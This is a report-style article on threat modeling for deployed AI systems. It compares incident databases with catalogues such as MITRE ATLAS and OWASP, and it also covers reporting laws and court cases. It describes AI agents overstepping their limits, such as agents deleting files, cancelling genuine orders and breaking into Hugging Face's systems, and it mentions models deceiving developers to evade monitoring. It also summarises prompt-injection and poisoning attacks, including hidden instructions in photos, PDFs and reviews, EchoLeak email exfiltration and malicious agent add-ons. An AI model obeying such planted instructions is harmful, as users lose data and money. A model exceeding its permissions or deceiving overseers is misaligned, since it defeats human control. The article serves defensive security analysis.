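# Incident-driven and taxonomy-driven threat modeling for deployed AI systems

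## What threat modeling is and where its two starting lists come from

Threat modeling is the practice of working out what could go wrong with a system, how it could happen, and what harm it would cause, then deciding what to do about it. The written result, a threat model, may be a page of notes or a long register of threats with an owner for each. The practice comes from software security. One of its best-known methods is STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack, such as spoofing an identity or tampering with data. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it in 1999, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

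Companies now also do threat modeling for AI systems already in use, such as customer service chatbots and agents that write and run code. Attackers threaten these systems as they do any software, but an AI system can also do harm without an attacker.

A team can start its threat model from records of what has already gone wrong with AI systems elsewhere, which makes the model incident-driven. If it starts instead from an existing catalogue of threats, attack techniques, weaknesses or risks, the model is taxonomy-driven.

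### The four questions

Many practitioners organise threat modeling around four questions that Adam Shostack, a security engineer who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, developed between 2006 and 2014. An invented example illustrates each question. A furniture shop adds a language-model chatbot to its website. The chatbot looks up orders, answers questions about returns and can pay refunds.

Engineers answer "What are we working on?" with a picture of the system, often a data flow diagram, but Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, accepts any sketch that gives people a shared understanding of the system. The shop's picture would show what reaches the model (customers' messages, photographs of damaged goods, order histories), what the model can do, and who sees the result.

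Asking "What can go wrong?" produces the list of threats. A customer might talk the chatbot into granting a refund the shop does not owe. The chatbot might invent a returns policy, or show one customer's address to another.

For each threat, the team then asks, "What are we going to do about it?" Shostack gives four options: mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it, or transfer it. The shop could cap refunds at fifty pounds, take the refund tool away from the chatbot, accept small losses, or insure against them.

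The last question is "Did we do a good job?" Shostack means whether the work was both effective and efficient. Over the longer run, he suggests, a team can look at whether penetration tests, bug bounties and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a working group of fifteen practitioners that included Shostack asks instead whether the job was "good enough"; Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* dates the Manifesto to 2020. Shostack thinks this wording helps organisations that are just starting but is less useful in the long term, because "good enough" is hard to define. Under either wording, a team that listed its threats without consulting an incident database may still need incident reports to learn whether the list was any good.

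### Two answers to "What can go wrong?"

An incident-driven team and a taxonomy-driven team differ in how they answer "What can go wrong?", but they can draw the same diagram, choose from the same remedies and review their work in the same way. Shostack deliberately kept that question loose so that people who have never learned a checklist like STRIDE could answer it too, though he thinks such checklists are useful. He also expects that a team with some practice may want more structure, and a starting list is one way to get it.

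Four sources of such lists come up constantly:

- The AI Incident Database is a public collection of events in which AI systems reportedly caused harm or nearly did. Its makers took inspiration from CVE and hope to make repeat incidents less likely, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).
- CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public register of software vulnerabilities, founded in 1999 according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, and it gives each disclosed flaw in a particular product its own identifier.
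- ATLAS is a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, which Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe on behalf of its publisher, MITRE, the American non-profit that also maintains CVE.
- OWASP, a foundation for software security, publishes ranked lists of the most critical risks, among them a Top 10 for applications built on large language models that OWASP (2026) revised in August.

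The first two hold records of particular events and particular flaws, while ATLAS and the OWASP lists hold kinds of threat.

The incident-driven team reads an incident record and asks whether the same thing could happen to its own system. Suppose the record describes an attacker who manipulated a customer-support chatbot into handing over control of somebody's account. The furniture shop's chatbot cannot change account details, so that could not happen there. But an attacker might use the same manipulation to reach its refund tool, so the team adds that threat to its list.

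The taxonomy-driven team asks whether each entry in its catalogue applies to the chatbot. The third entry on the 2026 OWASP list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, is "excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more power to act than its task requires. The team checks the chatbot's permissions, finds that nothing limits the size of a refund, and writes down much the same threat.

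Both teams have reached the refund tool, but with different information. The incident record describes a victim and a sequence of steps, and it gives some evidence that people really do this. The catalogue entry has none of these details, but it also covers ways of abusing a refund tool that nobody has recorded yet.

Security writers often expect threat modeling to start from a taxonomy. The opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine has a table that matches current AI frameworks to the four questions. The table puts ATLAS and the OWASP lists beside "What can go wrong?" and includes no incident database. The piece warns that a taxonomy alone is not enough, but its remedy is to add more frameworks: one for describing the system, one for choosing defences and one for governing the risk.

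### Incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm. For example, the shop's chatbot tells a customer that she has ninety days to return a sofa when she has thirty, and she loses the price of the sofa as a result. How large a part the system must play is a matter of judgment. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives a practical test: would the harm probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system? The guide also allows entries based on allegations, without a ruling on whether each one is true, so an entry is weaker evidence than the word "incident" suggests.

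A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, the chatbot might approve a £9,000 refund on a £90 lamp, and a clerk at the shop's bank might find the amount odd and stop the payment. Atherton and McGregor would count this as a near miss because the clerk is outside the system. If the chatbot's own refund limit had blocked the payment, they would usually not count it, because the safeguard would have worked as designed.

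Other bodies define an incident differently. The working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers both harm events and near misses. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* classifies an event that could plausibly lead to harm separately, as an "AI hazard". The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", a term that Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, interpret as excluding near misses. Two accurate counts of AI incidents can therefore differ considerably because they use different definitions.

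Even with a settled definition, the facts needed to apply it may be missing. Under one classification scheme that the AI Incident Database hosts, coders marked 41 incidents as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

A *vulnerability* is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. For example, the chatbot obeys instructions hidden in customers' photographs of damaged goods, which is a vulnerability even though no customer has hidden any so far. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) count a weakness as a vulnerability only if exploiting it harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of something. Many of the definitions that NIST, the American standards agency, collects under *vulnerability* are wider and include a weakness that could be "exploited or triggered". The word "triggered" matters for AI because a person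 with no bad intentions can trigger a weakness by asking an ordinary question.

### Demonstrated, realized, and nobody attacking

Catalogues and incident records both mix demonstrated failures with realized ones. A failure is *demonstrated* when someone has shown that it can happen. For example, a tester hired by the shop hides an instruction in a photograph of a broken chair, and a copy of the chatbot approves a refund that nobody is owed. A failure is *realized* when a real party has suffered a consequence, as when a thief uses the same trick on the live website and the shop loses £400.

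MITRE uses these words in a narrower sense. The scale in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) grades each ATLAS technique by the evidence for it. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise (an attack staged by friendly testers) or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The top grade therefore requires an attacker but does not, on its face, require that the victim lost anything.

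That leaves out a large class of events called *no-adversary failures*, which are harmful actions by an AI system that no attacker triggered. For example, an employee asks the chatbot to clear duplicate orders from the system, and it cancels forty genuine ones. The shop's customers wait weeks longer for their beds, so the failure is realized in the ordinary sense, but the scale doesn't cover it because it grades only attackers' techniques. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) criticizes ATLAS as a whole for concentrating on malicious intent and largely excluding failures such as unfair outputs and unintended behaviour. The AI Incident Database covers both malicious and accidental harm.

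It seems reasonable to include failures without an attacker in threat modeling, although one could object that they are not threats and that safety engineers should deal with them under another name. Shostack's question "What can go wrong?" does not mention an attacker, and he chose it partly to spare teams arguments over what counts as a threat. The Threat Modeling Manifesto also lists too much attention to adversaries among the habits that spoil threat modeling.

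### How far the two methods overlap

The methods differ in where they start, but neither kind of source is purely incidents or purely taxonomy. The 2026 OWASP list draws on thousands of recorded security incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by a security vendor, puts the number at 7,714 and notes that OWASP had never analysed such a body of incidents for the list before. The ranking is still based mainly on a community vote, which differed from the incident data in places. ATLAS also contains case studies of real attacks, and Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has begun issuing rapid reports on major AI security incidents as they occur. A team that works from either catalogue is therefore using incident evidence that other people have already sorted and judged.

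Incident databases, in turn, depend on categories. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, some of which sort incidents by the harm done and others by the cause of the failure. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any of them to the full database. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that most records have a title, a date and the parties involved, but the fields for harm type or failure mode are often empty. Anyone who wants to search the database by type of failure will therefore have to classify some incidents themselves.

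Categories also affect which records exist, because editors use them to decide what to admit. Two years after the AI Incident Database opened, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described a backlog of submissions about real risks that were not events. The editors now file such material as "issues". The same threat can therefore be classified differently in the database and in ATLAS, even when the facts are not in dispute. The tester's trick with the photograph of the chair would normally be an issue in the database, if editors accepted it at all, whereas ATLAS can list the technique behind it as demonstrated.

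### What a comparison has to settle

Whether a team should trust one starting list over the other, or pay for the labour of using both, turns on three questions.

One way to find out what each method misses is to measure coverage, the share of items in one source that have a match in the other. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) does part of this by searching the AI Incident Database and other sources for threats that ATLAS lacks. A missing match can have different explanations. An incident with no catalogue entry may reveal an oversight, or it may be a failure with no adversary, which the catalogue's makers never meant to include. A catalogue entry with no incident may describe a threat that nobody has carried out, or one that victims have not noticed or have not disclosed.

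Reporting distorts the incident record. Krawczyk and colleagues point out that many attacks on AI systems go unreported, and there is no reason to expect these to resemble the reported ones. A chatbot that insults a celebrity is likely to make the news, while the shop with forty cancelled orders apologizes to its customers and tells no one else. An event's inclusion probability, the chance that it ends up in a database, therefore varies with the kind of event. Counts also mislead when a failure is common just because the system is widely used. Converting a count into a rate requires the exposure, the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred, and incident records seldom include it.

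Catalogues seem to give earlier warning of new kinds of failure than incident databases do, because MITRE can list a technique on laboratory evidence alone, while an incident database records only events in which something went wrong or nearly did. But a catalogue's compilers can list only what someone has already imagined or observed, so they can miss failures that nobody imagined before they happened. Sidhu and colleagues count forecasting novel failure modes among the field's open problems.

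## How AI failures become incident records

An AI failure becomes an incident record only after someone notices it, someone makes it public, and an editor or a piece of software accepts it as an incident. A threat-modeling team reading these records learns nothing about failures that missed any of these steps, and learns only what other people thought worth writing down about the rest.

### From the event to a submission

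People often catch failures that monitoring misses. When the furniture shop's chatbot told the customer she had ninety days to return her sofa, nothing crashed, and the shop's monitoring software probably logged an ordinary conversation. She discovered the error only when the shop refused the return, and she lost the price of the sofa. Yan and colleagues (2025), whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, studied production incidents in generative AI cloud services and found that humans had reported 38.3% of them. When a harm spreads thinly over many people, the company running the system may have no way to see it, and detection then depends on the people affected.

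If the customer complains only to the shop, her case will never enter a public database. The AI Incident Database relies on public documents, which companies rarely volunteer. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 recorded incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. McGregor, who heads the non-profit that runs the database, points to product liability as one obstacle in his talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). Companies need to catalogue their accidents to make better products, but the same catalogue could help someone who sues them.

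Incident records draw mainly on material from journalists, researchers, police forces, regulators and people who go to court. Anyone may submit a link to the database for work they have published. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases built from news reports tend to over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English.

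An incident that nobody submits can go unrecorded for years. In September 2026 the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed among its newest entries the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reading system to monitor his estranged wife. A local news site had reported his arrest in October 2022. For almost four years, a police force that checked the database before buying such a system would not have found this case.

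### What an editor checks

Human editors review each submission. Atherton and McGregor give them five questions, and the sofa shows how these work.

The editor first checks whether the report describes a specific event. The sofa case does, but a general complaint that shop chatbots misstate policies would not. Next, the editor checks whether an identifiable AI system helped to cause the harm, although the exact model may remain unknown. The chatbot meets both conditions. The harm must also go beyond ordinary inconvenience, and the price of a sofa does. Finally, at least one source must support the essential facts. The customer's case would most likely fail here, because she has told only the shop. It might pass if she posted about it on social media, since the editors accept a first-hand post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it.

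The database excludes some events that a security engineer would expect it to include. It omits a chatbot outage, even one that locks out thousands of users, unless someone documents a serious consequence such as an interruption to emergency care. It also omits a leak of employee data from a company's AI programme if ordinary access controls failed and no AI component caused the exposure. Because of these admission rules, a team that finds few outages in the database can't infer how often chatbots go down.

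After accepting a submission, the editor separates the *report* (the source document) from the *incident* (the database's own short account of the event). Later articles, lawsuits and regulators' findings about the same event become further reports on the existing incident. According to figures that Krawczyk and colleagues took from an MIT tracker, the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four reports per incident.

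### Which fields get filled

The editor writes a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters, then names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. In the sofa example, the editor would list the shop as the deployer. The customer would be listed under a group, perhaps "chatbot users", because Atherton and McGregor prefer not to name private victims whose identity adds nothing to the record.

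The developer is harder to identify. The shop may never have said whose model it uses, and the editor must not guess from the style of the answers or from which company dominates the market. The editor can instead enter a general label such as "chatbot developers". A database search for failures of one company's model will therefore miss incidents where nobody disclosed that the model was involved.

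"Deployer" has a wider meaning in the database than in most of the literature on AI. It covers whoever used the system in the event, including attackers. Allmendinger and colleagues found that, for an incident at Meta, the database lists the hackers as deployers alongside the company whose AI system they exploited. So they had to work out again who had provided and who had deployed each system.

The date of an incident can also be hard to establish. Editors prefer the date the harm occurred, but may use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, the date of a news article. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, the records gave a start date for the harm for 1,036. The other 865 had only the date under which a database listed them. Some harms have no clear date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* gives the example of the Dutch childcare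 benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm was first used in the decisions, and hard to say when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care.

A threat modeler most wants to know what the system had permission to do, what triggered the failure, and which safeguard failed. The database has no required fields for this information. A good description may include it, but 500 characters leave little room, and the journalist who wrote the underlying story may not have asked about it.

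### Four collections compared

The OECD's monitor uses software instead of human submitters and editors. A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. For events that involve AI, the OECD uses a small language model to discard those that are clearly neither incidents nor hazards, then a larger one to sort the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models next classify each article separately, and an event's label changes if most of its articles receive a different one. Another model uses three of the articles to write a title and summary and assign a harm type. The OECD does not independently verify the content.

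This method can process more news than any editorial team could read, but its output needs care. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has an entry dated December 1, 2026 on a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data center into orbit, which the software labelled a hazard partly because of possible space debris. Another entry from that day records a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a *simulated* company network as an incident with "realized harm". The same entry mentions cyberattacks on the Canadian government, which apparently also have their own entry that day. This duplication may arise partly because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later coverage is likely to become a separate event.

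AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is closer to the AI Incident Database in that people curate it by hand and the public can submit cases. It counts an event as an incident only if the event has become public and has caused or potentially caused harm. It also collects controversies, which need not involve a single harmful event.

The Agent Incident Registry is much smaller and narrower. Kumar, HN and colleagues (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026) built it because general databases seldom record how an AI agent caused damage. They found 602 candidates by searching 17 channels, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, researchers' disclosures, academic demonstrations, threat intelligence, the press and court records. Software flagged pairs of possible duplicates based on shared identifiers, quotations, dates or similar titles, and a human curator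 ruled on every pair. Merging removed 115 duplicates and left 487 records.

Each record needs a source that the curators could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. Another 52 leads failed this test, and the team keeps them in quarantine and excludes them from all its statistics. Passing the test shows that somebody made a claim, but not that the claim is true. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues report no measure of agreement between independent coders. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that could have influenced what they chose to collect.

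The registry has fields for most of the information a threat modeler cannot find elsewhere: how the problem entered, how independently the agent was acting, whether it got past a safeguard, and whether anyone was actually harmed. But for 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not include what happened to any safeguards, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. Better forms alone will not fix this, because the people who publish accounts of these failures often do not have the information or do not release it.

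| Collection | What it admits | Where entries come from | What counts as one entry | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | Public submissions that human editors review | An event or connected episode, with all reports on it | 1,366 incidents in March |
| OECD monitor | Actual harm (incidents) and plausible future harm (hazards) | News articles that language models sort | A cluster of news coverage | About 19,533 incidents and hazards in early December |
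| AIAAIC | Public events that caused or could have caused harm, and controversies | Public sources and submissions, with human curation | An incident or a controversy | 2,872 distinct incidents in September, together with the AI Incident Database |
| Agent Incident Registry | Failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses involving agents | 17 source channels, with human curation | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | 487 records in September |

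The sizes in the table are not comparable. Allmendinger and colleagues pooled the first three collections, screened the OECD's records for actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 distinct incidents since 2016. The OECD monitor supplied 6,129 of these, the largest share but far fewer than its own headline number, which includes hazards and another three months of news. The other 2,872 came from the two hand-curated collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. The AI Incident Database had issued fewer than 1,700 incident numbers by late September, so AIAAIC must have supplied well over a thousand of the 2,872.

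Even within one database, counting entries is a poor way to measure harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. For 2024 they found two matching entries, each about one person. For 2025 they found twelve, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations because a few entries described patterns of use instead of single cases. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the number of conversations they represented rose by a factor of at least five thousand. Little of the increase in conversations need reflect a change in the chatbots, since the count depends largely on whether a source described one tragedy or a company's statistics.

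### Why a CVE record describes a weakness

Security teams have consulted vulnerability records for much longer than AI incident records. A vulnerability record describes a flaw rather than an incident. An organisation with authority to issue CVE identifiers, often the product's maker, gives the flaw a number and publishes a short description. The record names the product and the affected versions, indicates the type of weakness and links to at least one public reference. It need not name a victim or date an attack, since a flaw can be recorded even if nobody has exploited it.

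In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw, called EchoLeak, received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. A company that used Copilot could learn from the CVE record that it had been exposed and from Microsoft that a fix was in place. Neither source showed that anyone had lost data this way, and Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to a customer. Their registry lists EchoLeak as demonstrated. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, it would normally be an "issue".

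The difference between a recorded flaw and an attack matters more as the number of records grows. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in all kinds of software by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, which has become good at finding flaws. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which would be about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws. A team that treated each new record as evidence of an attack would nearly always be wrong. It would also undercount attacks that exploit the same flaw, because a flaw used in a thousand break-ins still has only one CVE record.

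Analysts do mix the two kinds of record. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests the 2026 OWASP ranking against 7,714 "incidents", of which 6,639 carried a usable label. Of the labelled records, 6,297 came from CVE and two other vulnerability databases, and only 342 came from AIAAIC. About 95% of the labelled evidence therefore consists of advisories and patch notes about software flaws. These records can show what kinds of mistake developers make, but they show far less about what happens to the people who use the software. They also exclude the sofa case, which involved no attacker and no flaw for an attacker to exploit.

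McGregor's talk suggests why vulnerability records far outnumber accident records. Companies already work together on vulnerabilities because they all gain from more secure products, so AI security, though technically hard, is commercially simpler than AI accidents.

### What court cases add

A court can turn an allegation into an established fact. In the best-known example, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, just after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims.

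The tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), gives details that a news story or database entry would lack. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so its wording was not in doubt. Air Canada had to explain itself, and argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both defences, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The furniture shop can add to its threat model that a correct returns policy elsewhere on its website may not protect it when the chatbot gets the policy wrong.

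The decision is much less useful for understanding the technical failure. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so a reader cannot tell whether a language model invented the rule or someone had written an outdated answer into a script. The two would call for different remedies, but the tribunal did not need to know which had happened because the airline was responsible either way. The tribunal decided on written submissions. A full trial can produce more technical detail, because witnesses testify under oath and each side can usually demand internal documents from the other.

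Few disputes reach a ruling. Most lawsuits settle, and a settlement usually leaves no finding about what happened. Atherton and McGregor therefore tell editors to keep calling the conduct "alleged" when a company settles without admitting fault. Many more harms never reach a lawyer. Moffatt pursued a few hundred dollars through a tribunal designed to be cheap and simple, but most people who lose that much because of a chatbot will not file a claim. People who do not know that an AI system played a part in a decision have even less reason to sue.

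Fabricated legal citations are exceptionally well documented because they come before a court. Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed documents citing precedents that a language model made up, which opposing counsel or the court can discover by looking them up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions that deal with such material. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025. In the AI Incident Database, an invented precedent counts as an incident once it enters a filing, but not if a lawyer catches it in a private draft. Comparing case counts could easily give the false impression that language models do more damage in law than in medicine or accounting, where no opposing party has the job of checking every reference.

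### What the law makes companies report

Mandatory reporting could capture failures that never reach the press or a court, but the requirements are narrow so far. Only the European Union, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 applies this definition to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 55 imposes a separate duty on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models.

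California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers only developers of frontier models, the largest and most expensive to train. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first three are tampering with or stealing a model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury; loss of control of a model, with the same result; and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but its final version adopts California's definition.

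| Law | Who must report | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies responsible for high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Originally due in August 2026 (see below) |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
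| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | From 2027 |

Article 73 is the only one of these four duties that applies far beyond the big AI laboratories, and its timing is the least settled. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in many cases until as late as December 2027, and Article 73 has little to apply to until those rules take effect. Even then, none of the four duties would cover the furniture shop's chatbot, because a customer service assistant is not a high-risk system and the shop does not develop frontier models.

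Even a serious event at a frontier developer can fall outside state reporting laws. In 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach does not meet California's definition of a reportable incident, though it appears to be the kind of event lawmakers wanted reported. Two of the definition's four forms require death or bodily injury, and nobody was physically hurt. A third covers catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The breach caused far less harm than that. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer, which breaking into another company's systems does not by itself involve. The breach would also fall outside New York's law, which uses the same definition.

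Even a reportable event might not reach the public. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither state requires the reports to be made public, and that in Europe the reports go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them. Regulators may therefore learn of failures that are in no database, while a company that wants to learn from other companies' failures still depends largely on the press, the courts and whatever developers choose to publish.

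## How threat catalogues for AI are compiled

A threat can enter a catalogue before it has harmed anyone. A researcher, a security company or a volunteer proposes an entry, which is then accepted by an editor or by vote. Catalogues therefore depend less than incident databases do on companies disclosing their failures, and more on who proposes entries and what they like to study.

### One ATLAS entry, field by field

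ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how attackers behave on ordinary computer networks. A *tactic* is an attacker's aim at some stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data. A *technique* is a way of achieving that aim, and some techniques divide into sub-techniques. A *mitigation* is a defence that MITRE links to the techniques it should hinder. A *case study* describes a real attack or a demonstration of one.

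The July 2026 data release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contains 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI: gaining access to a model, and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a substitute model to practise on.

One example of an entry is the technique "RAG poisoning". In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a store of documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the user's question. If a furniture shop's chatbot searches the shop's help pages and customer reviews, a fraudster could post a review containing a paragraph that looks like shop policy and promises refunds on damaged goods without a return.

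| Field | What the entry holds | What the shop can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0070 | A label that other teams and tools also use |
| Description | Attackers plant content in data that the system indexes, so that it turns up in later conversations | A reason to check who can write to the help pages and reviews |
| Platforms | Generative AI and agentic AI | The entry applies, because the chatbot generates text and can act |
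| Maturity | Demonstrated | The attack works on realistic systems, but MITRE has not recorded criminals using it |
| References | None | The shop must find the original research itself |
| Dates | Created in March 2025, changed in May 2026 | The entry is fairly new, and MITRE still maintains it |
| Tactic | Persistence | The planted text may affect many conversations until someone deletes it |
| Linked mitigation | Plant harmless test content in your own sources and fix whatever lets it through | A test the shop could run in an afternoon |

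The entry has no field for how often the attack happens, what it costs the attacker or how much victims lose. The shop would have to estimate all three before deciding how much to spend on a defence.

A complete attack usually combines several techniques. The fraudster would first find out which sources the chatbot searches, then write the false policy, plant it, and get the chatbot to use its refund tool. ATLAS lists a separate technique for each of these steps, so its number of techniques is a poor guide to how many different attacks exist. Separating the steps gives the shop four places to stop the fraud, but it still has to check whether each suggested defence fits its situation. For the last step, one of MITRE's mitigations is to make the user confirm each use of a tool. This protects an employee whose assistant has picked up a malicious instruction, but the shop's user is the fraudster,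 so a clerk would have to confirm the refund instead.

### What counts as evidence in ATLAS

MITRE introduced its three maturity grades (feasible, demonstrated and realized) in September 2025. In the July 2026 release, it grades jailbreaking a language model (getting it to ignore its safety rules) as realized and RAG poisoning as demonstrated. It grades extracting a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions from its operator, as only feasible.

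That last grade is surprisingly low, because one of MITRE's own case studies describes a researcher who got an AI assistant on the public internet to expose its system prompt through its chat window. ATLAS has a second, very similar entry for discovering a system prompt, which MITRE grades as demonstrated. MITRE most likely linked the evidence to only one of the two entries. A low grade can therefore mean that nobody has matched the evidence to the entry, which matters if a team uses the grades to set priorities. A high grade also has limits, because a single incident is enough for a technique to be graded as realized.

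MITRE labels each case study an incident or an exercise. Of thirteen consecutive case studies added between December 2025 and March 2026, five are incidents and eight are exercises. The labels seem to depend more on who carried out the attack than on its consequences.

MITRE classifies a July 2025 attack on Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, as an incident. An intruder added instructions to the assistant for an AI agent to wipe users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered version, but a syntax error stopped the code from running, and Amazon said no customer was affected.

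In January 2026, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a booby-trapped add-on for ClawdBot (now called OpenClaw), an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Sixteen people downloaded and ran the add-on within eight hours. O'Reilly used his access only to warn them, and MITRE calls the incident an exercise.

The other four incidents are also mixed. In two, spies used AI services to attack ordinary computers. One group's malware used a language model to write its commands, and the other group hid its commands by sending them through an OpenAI programming interface. In another incident, prototype malware carried a message meant to fool AI malware detectors, but the message failed on every model the researchers tested. Only the fifth describes a successful attack through victims' own AI tools. Someone published a fake connector between AI agents and the email service Postmark,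 waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then released a version that secretly copied every email to the attacker. A team would need to read each ATLAS incident before counting it as evidence of harm.

### Who adds to ATLAS

MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 13 case studies. By August 2026 there were 57, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), an article by the security training body EC-Council. MITRE added 24 of these after September 2025, compared with 20 in the four years before.

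| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| July 2026 | 101 | 77 | 57 (as of August) |

Until 2025, MITRE typically published three to five updates a year. By May 2026 it had moved to monthly releases, which Cunningham and Dotter say get updates out faster. Much of the recent growth came from a project that MITRE began in 2024 with members of its research centre. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and they thank 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and five banks.

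Some entries now appear within two weeks of the events they describe. MITRE added four OpenClaw case studies to ATLAS on February 6, and the oldest event in them had happened on January 25. Three days later, Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, described how MITRE mapped the cases to ATLAS techniques and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Sundar calls the cases incidents, but all four are exercises by researchers.

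Other ATLAS entries take much longer to appear. In October 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that instructions hidden in a PDF could make an agent running on Anthropic's Claude delete a user's files. MITRE added the case fifteen months later, in January 2026. The date of an ATLAS entry is therefore weak evidence of when an attack became possible.

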